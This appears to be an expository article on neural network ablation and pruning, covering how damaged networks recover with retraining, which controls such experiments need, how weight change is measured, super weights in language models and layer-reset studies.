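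Another test is to retrain on data that contains no examples of the lost skill. Suppose an ablated digit classifier misreads every 7 and is then retrained on the other nine digits. If it recognises 7s again, it can't have learned them from the new data. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the ability was gone, because the retraining discourages the answer "7". The Wikipedia experiment is a weak version of this test. When Chen and colleagues trained the matrix, accuracy on the text-continuation test HellaSwag rose from 57.7% to 64.5%. The Wikipedia passages contained no HellaSwag-style questions, but they did give practice in predicting text, which helps with the test.

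### How fast is fast?

Recovering a skill in far fewer steps than the original training took also suggests that some of what the network learned survived the ablation. Zimmer and colleagues make this argument, and Michaud and colleagues made it for small networks that recovered within 1,000 steps. The argument depends on knowing how long the network originally took to learn the skill.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained the small language model DistilBERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then set to zero the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. The F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more epochs of training brought it back to 0.915. This recovery may not be unusually fast, because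 the model had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally and two may be enough to learn most of it again.

The neurons associated with place names were also distributed differently across the layers after retraining. In the last layer, their share fell from 22% to 9% of the remaining neurons, while in layer 4 it rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. This fits neither explanation neatly, because related features had survived and training adapted them to replace the missing ones. Lo and colleagues describe this as a tendency, because the link between a neuron's old and new concepts varied widely.

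### Controls for a recovery experiment

Each control in this table prevents a different mistake.

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Train the intact network for the same extra steps | Counting the benefit of extra training as recovery |
| Train a network of the reduced size from scratch | Crediting the surviving weights with what the data could teach any such network |
| Put random weights in place of the removed part, then train | Confusing the loss of what the part had learned with the loss of its size |
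| Test on tasks outside the recovery data | Mistaking practice on one task for general recovery |

Lo and colleagues' results for a second model, DistilGPT2, show why the first control matters. Its F1 score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after the ablation, then rose to 0.507 after eight epochs of retraining. The retrained model outscored the original, so the original evidently had room to improve. If the same eight epochs would have brought the intact model to 0.55, the ablation would still have lowered the final score by 0.043. Removing an equal number of random neurons instead did more harm, lowering the score to 0.219, which is evidence against Lo and colleagues' view that they had removed the features most important to this model.

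Researchers have disagreed for years about the second control. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared pruned and retrained image classifiers with networks of the same reduced shape trained from random weights. They trained the new networks with either as many epochs as the original large network or about as much computation. On CIFAR-10, a pruned VGG-16 reached 93.41% accuracy, while the new networks reached 93.62% with matched epochs and 93.78% with matched computation. They found the same pattern for most methods that remove whole filters, and concluded that the inherited weights usually did not help the smaller network.

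That conclusion partly depended on how they retrained the pruned networks. They followed the common practice of using the lowest learning rate from the original training, which makes only small adjustments at each step. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that with a better learning rate schedule, pruned ResNet-34 networks did better than networks trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes conflicting results from several groups, but reports that in its own comparison, retraining a pruned network generally worked better than training one from scratch.

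*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) controlled the amount of training data in a study of language models. The researchers trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, used several methods to remove about half of it, and retrained each reduced model on another 50 billion. They also trained models with the same reduced designs from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests for three of the methods.

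| What they removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained on 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Units in every layer | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

A model pruned by removing whole layers scored 3.7 points higher than one that inherited no weights but received equal retraining. The second model still reached 60.7%, so most of the pruned model's final score could have come from the recovery data alone. Gromov and colleagues used at most 328 million tokens for retraining after pruning, about 150 times fewer than in this comparison, which leaves much less room for relearning.

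When the new models were trained on all 250 billion tokens, they overtook the pruned ones in the first two rows but not in the third. Xu and colleagues infer that pruning preserves knowledge that extra data can't replace only when it removes single weights. Their results don't fully support this, because two other methods that remove larger parts also stayed ahead, by 1.4 and 0.6 points.

The third control helps explain an incomplete recovery. If a network with a fresh random part recovers fully and a network without the part doesn't, the smaller size may be the problem. If neither recovers, more data or better training might be necessary. But random weights also disturb the network until training adjusts them. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method that replaces deleted layers with a small random network and trains it. When they deleted five layers from LLaMA-3-8B, this method gave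 an average accuracy of 55.1%, compared with 66.7% when they left the gap empty. The replacement helped on LLaMA-2-7B, so a poor result with random weights may only mean that the training was unsuitable.

The Wikipedia experiment also illustrates the fourth control. Before training the matrix, Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity 3.4 times the original on text from the same Wikipedia collection and 2.8 times the original on general web text. After training, the ratios were 1.6 and 1.9, so a test on Wikipedia alone would have exaggerated the recovery.

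### Where retraining falls short

Shrestha and colleagues studied how far language models recover from losing a quarter of their layers with only moderate amounts of data and computing power. They removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B and seven from Qwen2.5-7B, choosing them in three ways. The first, like Gromov and colleagues' method, removed layers that hardly changed the direction of the residual stream. The second removed layers from the end. The third repeatedly removed whichever layer's removal lowered a test score least.

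For the recovery training, the researchers took questions and instructions from two public collections and discarded the supplied answers. They generated new answers with the intact model and trained the damaged model to reproduce them. To fit the training onto one graphics processor, they froze the damaged model's weights and trained a small set of added weights.

With the first way of choosing layers and the larger collection, Llama recovered to 90% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests, but only to 63% on four tests that require written output. Among those four, it recovered to 76% on school mathematics (GSM8K), 75% on news summaries, and 63% and 39% on two programming tests.

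Part of the contrast between 90% and 63% comes from guessing. The intact Llama scored about 74% on one multiple-choice test with two options, so a model that guessed every answer would score 50% and appear to have kept 68% of its ability. On GSM8K, guessing would score almost nothing. The choice of training answers also mattered, because Llama kept only 32% of its score on the written tests when the researchers used the same instructions with the collection's own answers.

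The researchers then gave three models more favourable conditions on GSM8K. Each intact model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, and the researchers trained all the weights of the damaged models on these solutions. Before this training, the damaged Llama solved 0.9% of the test problems and the damaged Qwen solved 2.1%.

| Model | Best score after retraining, % | Intact model, % | Correct solutions in the training data, % |
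|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 51.5 | 79.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen | 65.2 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| Mistral | 11.3 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

Wrong solutions in the training data may have lowered Mistral's scores, but they don't explain the shortfall in Llama and Qwen. Each score is the highest the model reached on the test problems during training, so the scores somewhat overstate performance.

Even so, these scores are not upper limits, because the specialised training was not the best available for at least two of the three models. Llama had already reached 60.1% on GSM8K after training on the general instructions, more than after training specifically on mathematics. Mistral reached 28.5% in another experiment, which removed seven layers instead of eight and added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

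Using about ten times as much general data also helped unevenly. Qwen's score on GSM8K rose from 33% to 54% of the original, but its score on one programming test fell from 40% to 26%, and on summaries from 86% to 72%. The average over the four written tests rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%, so testing only mathematics would have wrongly suggested a general recovery.

### Arithmetic and brackets

To find out which abilities were missing, Shrestha and colleagues repeated their one-token arithmetic test on the retrained models. They also asked Qwen to complete lines of code that lacked only the final closing bracket. Removing layer 23 alone had already led Qwen to make many more bracket errors when writing code. The table shows Qwen's accuracy with seven layers removed.

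| Test | Intact, % | Seven layers removed, % | After retraining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one token | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Closing bracket, one token | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Errors that build up over a long answer can't explain the one-token results. Retraining restored 37 of the 59 points lost on arithmetic, but only 9.5 of the 45 lost on brackets.

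But weaker arithmetic accounts for only part of the damage to mathematical reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the retrained one. Purely arithmetical mistakes rose from 14 to 23, while reasoning mistakes barely changed, from 67 to 66. Out of 1,000 problems, though, the intact model would get about 106 wrong and the retrained one about 706. If the sample's proportions hold for all of these wrong answers, reasoning mistakes would rise from about 71 to 466 and purely arithmetical ones from about 15 to 162, so most of the additional failures would be mistakes in reasoning.

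### Why a failure to recover is ambiguous

An incomplete recovery may mean that the network had too little data, that the training method was poor, or that the smaller network can't perform the task as well. The history of one 16-layer model shows how easily a researcher could confuse a lack of data with a lack of capacity.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, deleted half of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the resulting model, called Minitron, on 94 billion tokens to match the full model's output probabilities. Minitron scored 16.8% on GSM8K, compared with 48.6% for the original. After Shrestha and colleagues trained Minitron further on general instructions, it reached only 23.9% and still did badly at simple arithmetic.

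The low score after 94 billion tokens was not the limit of a 16-layer network. Sreenivas and colleagues also trained Minitron on mathematics and code, then on instructions and human preferences. After that it scored 71.1%, against 83.8% for the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions. It is less clear whether the later training reconnected old abilities or taught new ones, since it included plenty of mathematics. Giving the same training to a 16-layer network with no inherited weights would help to answer that.

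A poor training method can hide a network's abilities in the same way. The dispute over pruned image classifiers was partly about the learning rate. Mistral's GSM8K score fell sharply when Shrestha and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for too long. Xu and colleagues guarded against this problem by trying five maximum learning rates for each experiment.

To test for a real limit, a researcher can train a network of the reduced size from scratch. If it performs well, the architecture is large enough, and the damaged network's failure must have another cause. If it also performs badly, the cause is still unknown, because the new network may have had too little data or poor training. Shrestha and colleagues did not run this comparison. They claim only that recovery remained incomplete in the settings they tested, not that it is impossible.

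## Measuring how far the weights moved

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a network recovered, so researchers compare the surviving weights after recovery training with a copy saved before the ablation. A unit whose weights have hardly moved probably still computes much the same thing, while one whose weights have moved a long way may now compute something different. Both inferences can be wrong, because a network can compute the same function with very different weights, and a small change to some weights can badly disrupt that function.

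### Four measures of change

Let w be the n weights of a unit or layer at one time, and w′ the same weights later. Three common measures compare them weight by weight:

- distance per weight = ‖w′ − w‖ ÷ √n
- largest change = the maximum of |w′ᵢ − wᵢ| over all weights i
- cosine similarity = (w · w′) ÷ (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

Dividing the distance by √n, where n is the number of weights in the layer, makes layers of different sizes comparable. If every weight moves by 0.01, the undivided distance is 1 for a layer of 10,000 weights and 0.1 for a layer of 100, but dividing by √n gives 0.01 for both.

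A fourth approach compares the distribution of weight values before and after, without tracking which weight has which value. Meyes and colleagues did this for their digit classifier with the Mann-Whitney test, using its p-value as their measure. The p-value tends to shrink as the number of weights grows, so it can rank units that all have 784 incoming weights but can't compare layers of different sizes.

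In this invented example, four weights start at (1, 2, 2, 4).

| Weights afterwards | Distance per weight | Largest change | Cosine similarity | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 4 | 0.60 | One value lower |
| (3, 4, 4, 6) | 2.0 | 2 | 0.98 | All values higher |
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | 2.1 | 3 | 0.64 | Unchanged |
| (2, 4, 4, 8) | 2.5 | 4 | 1.00 | All values higher |

In the third row, two weights have swapped values. The unit may now respond to something quite different, but comparing distributions doesn't detect the change. In the last row, every weight has doubled. The distance is the largest of the four, but the cosine similarity is still 1.

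The meaning of a low cosine also depends on the number of weights. With n weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore typical of chance with 100 weights, but ten times the typical chance value with 10,000.

### Which two networks to compare

Suppose a weight starts at 0.10 and reaches 0.50 in the original training. It survives an ablation, and after recovery training it is 0.62. In an intact copy of the network that had the same extra training, it is 0.60.

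| Networks compared | Values | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Initial and trained | 0.10 and 0.50 | The original training |
| Trained and retrained after ablation | 0.50 and 0.62 | The ablation and the extra training together |
| Retrained after ablation and retrained intact | 0.62 and 0.60 | The ablation |

Someone who compared only the trained and retrained networks would attribute the whole change of 0.12 to the ablation, although 0.10 of it would have happened anyway. Isolating the effect of the ablation requires training the intact copy on the same examples in the same order, with the same settings.

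Even then, a difference of 0.02 may be noise. A researcher can check by retraining another intact copy with the examples in a different order. If the weight ends up at 0.57 in that copy, chance alone can produce a difference of 0.03. All these calculations should exclude the removed weights, because the researcher, not the training, set them to zero.

### Different weights, same function

Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 5, it computes 2 × 5 = 10 and passes on 10 × 3 = 30. With an incoming weight of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.3, it computes 100 and again passes on 30. For any negative input, both versions pass on 0. The incoming weight has moved by 18 and the outgoing one by 2.7, yet the two versions produce the same output for every input.

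*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives the general rule. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive number λ, and divide its outgoing weights by λ, the network's function stays the same. Since λ can be as large as you like, there is no limit to how far apart the weights of two networks that compute the same function can be.

Cosine similarity solves only part of the problem. It is 1 for the incoming weights alone, because only their scale has changed, but 0.57 for both weights together, (2, 3) and (20, 0.3).

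Changes of equal size can also have very different effects. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight raises the output from 30 to 31 in the first version and from 30 to 40 in the second.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) makes a similar argument about flatness, meaning how slowly a network's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. Changing the weights in a way that leaves every prediction the same can make a flat region sharp or a sharp one flat.

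If two units in a layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, but the distance between the old and new weights can also be large. This matters most when comparing networks trained from different random starts, because matching units are rarely in the same position in the layer. It is less of a problem when both networks began as copies of one trained network.

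To find out whether the function has changed, researchers have to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs. They can count how many answers differ, or compare the activations layer by layer.

### Normalisation, weight decay and learning rate

In a network with batch normalisation, scale matters even less. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles its outputs and their spread. Batch normalisation divides the outputs by their spread, so the next layer receives the same values as before once the recorded spread has been updated. Only the direction of the filter's weights matters, so cosine similarity is a better measure than distance. A step of a given length also turns a long set of weights less than a short one. A step of 0.1 at right angles to the weights turns them by 5.7 degrees if their length is 1, but by 0.6 degrees if it is 10.

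Weight decay, a common way to penalise large weights, shrinks every weight at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.99995. After 20,000 steps, a weight of 1 that received no other adjustment would shrink to 0.37. A unit that learned nothing could therefore end up far from its initial values.

The learning rate limits how far weights can move during recovery training. Adam, a popular training method, rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so at a rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps can move a weight by about 0.1 at most. Small weight changes during recovery may therefore be due to a low learning rate rather than the network having little to relearn.

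### Distance and the harm done by a reset

In the digit classifier, removing a unit tended to do more harm if its incoming weights had changed more. The incoming weights of the four least important units had not changed significantly. If this pattern also held for whole layers, researchers could find the important ones without testing them.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found that neither the distance a layer moved per weight during training nor the largest change in any of its weights obviously tracked the damage caused by resetting that layer. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on the MNIST digits, without weight decay or batch normalisation, to limit other influences on the weights. They then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting the first layer badly damaged the network, but resetting any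 other layer did little harm.

That was a judgement by eye about four layers, and the group's larger networks gave mixed results. In VGG16, the late layers that were safe to reset had moved less per weight than the others, so distance seemed to track the damage from resetting. But some single weights in those layers had moved a long way, so the largest change in a layer would have been a misleading measure. In ResNet50, the layers that were harmful to reset had moved only slightly further than the rest. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay and batch normalisation, the pattern became less clear.

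Distance can be misleading, as one of these ResNet50 networks shows. After the first epoch on CIFAR-10, a few layers were further from their initial weights than they were at the end of training. For many layers, resetting the weights to their values from that epoch did more harm than resetting them to their initial values.

The results for units and for layers can both be right. The 20 units in the digit classifier's first layer had the same number of inputs, and their initial weights came from the same distribution. Layers differ in both respects, and scores that work for comparisons within a layer often fail for comparisons between layers, as Amjad and colleagues found for mutual information.

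The two studies also did different kinds of damage, since Meyes and colleagues set units to zero while Zhang and colleagues reset layers to their earlier weights. A unit whose weights never moved loses nothing in a reset, but setting it to zero may still hurt if later units have learned to use its random output. Distance should therefore predict the harm from a reset better than the harm from zeroing. It often failed to predict even the harm from a reset, which suggests that we also need to know a layer's sensitivity, meaning how much a given change to the layer alters the network's answers.

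### Module criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, included sensitivity in the measure. A module in their experiments is a single convolutional or fully connected layer. In an 18-layer residual network, they also found that how far a module's weights had moved from their starting values did not distinguish the modules that were harmful to reset from the rest.

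Instead of resetting a module in one jump, they moved it back gradually along a straight line:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_initial + α θ_trained.

At α = 1 the module has its trained weights, and at α = 0 its initial ones. They also added random noise with standard deviation σ to the module's weights, to see how precise the weights have to be. The other modules kept their trained weights. Criticality is then

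the smallest value of α² ‖θ_trained − θ_initial‖² ÷ σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen threshold, such as 10%.

Suppose two modules have both moved a distance of 10. The first can be moved back to α = 0.1 and tolerate noise of σ = 0.1, so its criticality is at most 0.01 × 100 ÷ 0.01 = 100. The second can be moved back only to α = 0.9 and tolerates noise of σ = 0.05, so its criticality is 0.81 × 100 ÷ 0.0025 = 32,400. If a module can be moved all the way back to its initial weights, its criticality is zero, however far it moved in training.

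Dividing by the noise also helps with the rescaling problem. Multiplying a module's initial and trained weights by 10, and compensating in the next module, makes the distance ten times larger. But the module also tolerates ten times as much noise, so the ratio stays the same as long as σ remains below the definition's limit of 1.

Chatterji and colleagues tested the measure by adding up the criticality of all modules in each of nine image classifiers. They checked whether these totals ranked the networks in the same order as the gap between training and test error. Each score in the table is the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

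| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the initial weights | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Squared distance divided by tolerated noise | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Criticality | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Nine networks form 36 pairs. On CIFAR-100, criticality's score of 0.55 means it ordered 28 of them correctly, compared with 24 for plain distance. An improvement of four pairs, from only nine networks, is weak evidence for a general claim.

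The comparison also ranks whole networks, so it doesn't test whether criticality correctly ranks the layers within a network. Criticality also lacks the main advantage of weight distance, because researchers have to run the network on its training images many times with altered weights to compute it. This takes more work than resetting each layer and measuring the drop.

### Are the largest weights the most important?

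Many pruning methods select weights by size instead of movement and remove the smallest. In a July 2026 study of image classifiers, Chen and colleagues tested the assumption that the smallest weights matter least. They use "neurons" to mean single weights, so their results concern weight size and don't show which units matter.

They ranked all the weights of a network by absolute size, and also by how much accuracy the network lost when each weight was set to zero in turn. On CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a collection of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes, the top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so a weight's size only weakly predicted the effect of removing it. The overlap was 42% in a small network that Chen and colleagues trained on charts of futures prices.

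The true overlap may be higher than the measured one. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the study, has about 11 million weights, and the study's CIFAR-10 test set has 6,000 images. Changing one answer shifts accuracy by 0.017 percentage points, and removing one weight will often change no answers. The ranking by accuracy is then mostly ties and noise, which brings the measured overlap closer to 10%. Chen and colleagues consider this ranking most reliable for their smallest network.

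Altering a tenth of the weights at once gives a stronger signal. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 6.3 points when made to a random tenth and by 1.3 points when made to the smallest tenth. Chen and colleagues made eight such comparisons in two residual networks, adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and the largest tenth was the most sensitive in seven of the eight. The differences were greater when they multiplied or divided the weights, but this changes large weights by larger amounts.

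Finally, they removed one tenth of the weights at a time, held it at zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. In the two residual networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy without the largest tenth stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing. The paper's abstract reports a much smaller loss of 10–20%. When they removed any other tenth, accuracy recovered almost completely. When they divided the largest tenth more finely, the damage that retraining could not repair was concentrated around the top 0.1% of weights, or roughly 11,000 weights in ResNet-18.

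Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to recover partly because it had lost capacity. The number of missing weights can't be the whole explanation, since every tenth has the same number. Their location may matter more, because a ranking across the whole network mixes layers whose weights differ in typical size, and the top 0.1% could include a large part of one small layer.

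Batch normalisation is another possible cause, because its learned scale for each channel usually starts at 1, far above most filter weights. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these scales, about 0.04% of its parameters. If the ranking included them, zeroing the top 0.1% would have switched off whole channels permanently. Ranking the weights within each layer, without these scales, would show whether the largest weights are irreplaceable. The study doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so its figures are best read as rough estimates.

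### Super weights

Some language models depend very heavily on single weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of removing one weight from Llama-7B with the effect of removing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than that one.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests, % | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
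| Intact | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 |

The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP block, which writes the block's output into the residual stream. It multiplies an unusually large input, which creates one of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. The residual connections then carry this activation through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight shrank the activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose to about 50%, so the smaller activation explains less than half of the lost accuracy.

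To find such weights, they ran one prompt through a model and looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of these matrices. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer such weights, and none had more than six.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they set the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix to zero, which made almost no difference. One of these other models had larger top weights (1.20) than OLMo-1B (0.83), which collapsed.

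This is good evidence that size alone doesn't identify a super weight. It is weaker evidence that some models have no super weights, which the paper also concludes. In the five unaffected models, Subramanian and colleagues searched by size instead of looking for spikes, so they may have missed super weights that were not among the largest weights.

They also trained only the 4,096 most prominent weights of OLMo-1B, with everything else frozen, and accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. In a single run that instead trained 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.2%. Training had changed the prominent weights by only 8% on average, so modest changes to a few thousand weights out of more than a billion can ruin a model's accuracy.

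### A repair that didn't restore the weight

In an informal experiment on a laptop, an independent researcher removed one super weight from OLMo-1B and then tried to repair the model without putting the weight back. The removal raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. Given the words "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued with "the ocean" and then repeated itself.

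The researcher froze the whole model and added a trainable patch to the row of the matrix that had contained the weight. A row holds 8,192 weights that together produce one of the 2,048 numbers the MLP block adds to the residual stream. Training the patched model for 400 steps to match the intact model's output probabilities lowered perplexity to 25.2. This reversed 93% of the increase in average loss, though perplexity was still 45% higher than in the intact model. The patched model completed the sentence about Tokyo with "Japan".

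The patch had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 to the original row, so the two were nearly at right angles. The researcher concluded that training had found a new solution instead of relearning the old weight. The cosine alone is poor evidence for this, because a patch that only restored the missing weight would be zero everywhere else, and its cosine with the full row would be well below 1 unless that weight made up nearly the whole length of the row. If the weight were half as large as the row's length, the cosine would be 0.5.

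The patch's length, 3.01, is better evidence because it was 2.6 times the length of the entire original row. A patch that restored only one weight would have been no longer than the row. Keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries also made the repair much worse, so the repair depended on more than one or two weights.

The ablated model was trained to match the intact model's output probabilities. An intact copy already matches them, so there would have been no error for the same training to correct. The patch is therefore a response to the ablation, not a by-product of extra training.

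This experiment shows that OLMo-1B can work nearly as well as before with this weight missing and a very different row in its place. It is a practical case of what the ReLU example shows in theory, except that the functions here are only similar rather than identical. One experiment can't show how often such repairs succeed, or whether other models would recover as easily.

It also doesn't show that the model uses an entirely new route. Yu and colleagues list a second super weight in the same row of OLMo-1B, which the experiment left in place, and the patch may have relied on it. The patch could also write to the same position in the residual stream as the missing weight, so it may have rebuilt the massive activation from other inputs. Measuring that activation after the repair would test whether it was rebuilt, and training an equally large patch in a different row would show whether the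 location mattered.

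## Judging whether a network is larger than its task needs

Many networks in the earlier experiments lost large parts and still did well, so it is tempting to conclude that they were bigger than necessary. That could mean any of three things:

- The trained network does not use some of its parts.
- A smaller network could compute the same function.
- A smaller network could learn to do as well.

Ablation directly tests only whether a trained network uses its parts. Suppose a network with 100 hidden units has an accuracy of 97%. If a researcher removes 60 units at once and accuracy stays at 97%, the network did not need those units on the test data, and the remaining 40 form a smaller network that does the job. But if accuracy falls to 50%, 40 units with different weights might still be enough to compute the same function. In the earlier example, one copy of a unit with a different outgoing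 weight could replace the two copies with weights of 5.5 and −4.5.

A harmless removal doesn't show whether a small network could have learned the task from scratch. Suppose a network cut down to 40 units still scores 97%, but new 40-unit networks trained from random weights reach only 93%. Then 40 units are enough to score 97%, but training a network of that size doesn't find the weights that do it. Training failed in a similar way in the 2019 textbook, where about half of the two-neuron networks didn't learn a task that two neurons can do.

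### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues used their layer resets to study how the number of dispensable layers depends on a network's size and how difficult its task is. They called a layer "ambient" (in a later version of the paper, "robust") if resetting it hardly changed the error rate, and "critical" if the error rate rose sharply.

When Zhang and colleagues reset layers of their digit classifier to their starting weights, only the first layer proved critical. When they used fresh random weights instead, every layer was critical, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. So the network did use its later layers, even though it didn't need their training. Zhang and colleagues infer that the network has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests, since starting weights contain no information about the training data. This is a reasonable measure of how much the network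 learned, but it doesn't show that the network could work without its later layers.

They then trained fully connected networks of different widths on the MNIST digits. Resetting a layer other than the first did less harm in wider networks. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes and a similar number of training images but is harder to classify. Residual networks, whose layers come in blocks of two or three with a residual connection around each block, gave a similar result. Many blocks that could be reset with little harm in networks trained on CIFAR-10 were critical in networks trained on ImageNet, especially in small networks such as ResNet-18.

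A network may tolerate resetting any one of several layers to its starting weights, but not resetting them all together. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers, each layer after the first was robust to being reset alone, but resetting all of them at once did serious damage. Resetting every other layer did much less damage. The deeper residual networks behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, where about half of the layers could be reset together if chosen carefully. Su and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed neighbouring layers from language models.

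### Leaving the blocks out from the start

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether smaller networks could learn the same tasks. The table shows error rates in percent. For the third column, they reset one block of a trained network at a time and averaged the results. For the fourth, they kept a set of blocks at their starting weights throughout training, and for the last, they removed the same blocks before training.

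| Network and images | Intact | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

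These networks have four stages, and the set included every block except the first in each stage. Removing the set takes out 46 of ResNet-152's 50 blocks and leaves four. The other two networks shrink to the same four blocks, so the last column has only one value for each collection of images.

Resetting one block of ResNet-152 raised the error rate by an average of only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. Training the network without 46 of its blocks from the start, which left four, raised it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.8 on ImageNet. Four blocks were therefore nearly enough for CIFAR-10 but far too few for ImageNet, although both networks had seemed to have many blocks to spare when only one was reset.

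The single resets were misleading because 49 trained blocks remained in place each time. Suppose a task needs any 30 of the 46 blocks. Resetting any one of them doesn't hurt performance, because 45 are left. Single resets would give the same result for a task that needs none of the 46, so they can't show whether a network has 16 spare blocks or 46.

In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, resetting a block raised the error rate by 3.8 points on average, but the standard deviation was 5.4 points, so some blocks must have mattered far more than others.

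The fourth column shows that blocks can help without any training. With its 46 blocks fixed at their random starting weights, ResNet-152 had an error rate of 35.75% on ImageNet, 5.75 points lower than without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random processing is useful on the harder task. But the benefit is not general, since ResNet-50 did worse with untrained blocks than with no blocks on both image datasets.

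### Speech recognition and robot arms

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) repeated the resets on speech-to-text models. They trained models with 10, 31 and 119 million parameters five times each, then gave the 16 or 17 main layers fresh random weights, one layer at a time. Larger models had more robust layers, and the results for each layer varied less between runs. This is good evidence that the effect of size extends beyond image classifiers.

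The largest model was more sensitive to resets with batch normalisation than with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels separately for each input. One possible reason is that the averages recorded by batch normalisation no longer match the network's activations after a reset. The number of robust layers changed even though the model's size and task did not, so this number can't be a pure measure of spare capacity.

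The resets did help predict which layers could do without some units during further training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a similar speech model on a new kind of recording, they temporarily dropped half of the units in selected layers. The model got 6.6% of words wrong when they dropped units from the four most robust layers, and 7.3% when they dropped them from the four most critical.

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) kept the architecture nearly constant and varied the task. Their networks used camera images to control simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. In the harder version, the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at random. The performance of networks trained on this version dropped more when the researchers reset layers to their values from early or intermediate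 training, so their layers needed longer to learn what the task required.

Resetting the recurrent layer, which carries information from one moment to the next, to its starting weights did little harm to nearly all the networks. To check whether the networks used this layer, Dai and colleagues held its internal state at its average value, so that it could no longer pass on information about earlier moments. One type of robot arm, working from images alone, still reached 98.8% of targets in the easier version of the task, down from 100%, but its success rate in the harder version fell from 98.3% to 65.8%. The networks trained on the harder version therefore depended on the recurrent layer, even though the reset had made it look dispensable. Evidently, the layer's random starting weights were good enough to carry forward the information the task required.

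### How the removable share changes with width

If a task needs a fixed number of weights, networks of different widths should be about the same size after pruning. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested this by training networks at between 0.1 and 5 times their normal width. They then removed the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The table gives the results for fully connected networks on MNIST. The last column is the product of the two before it.

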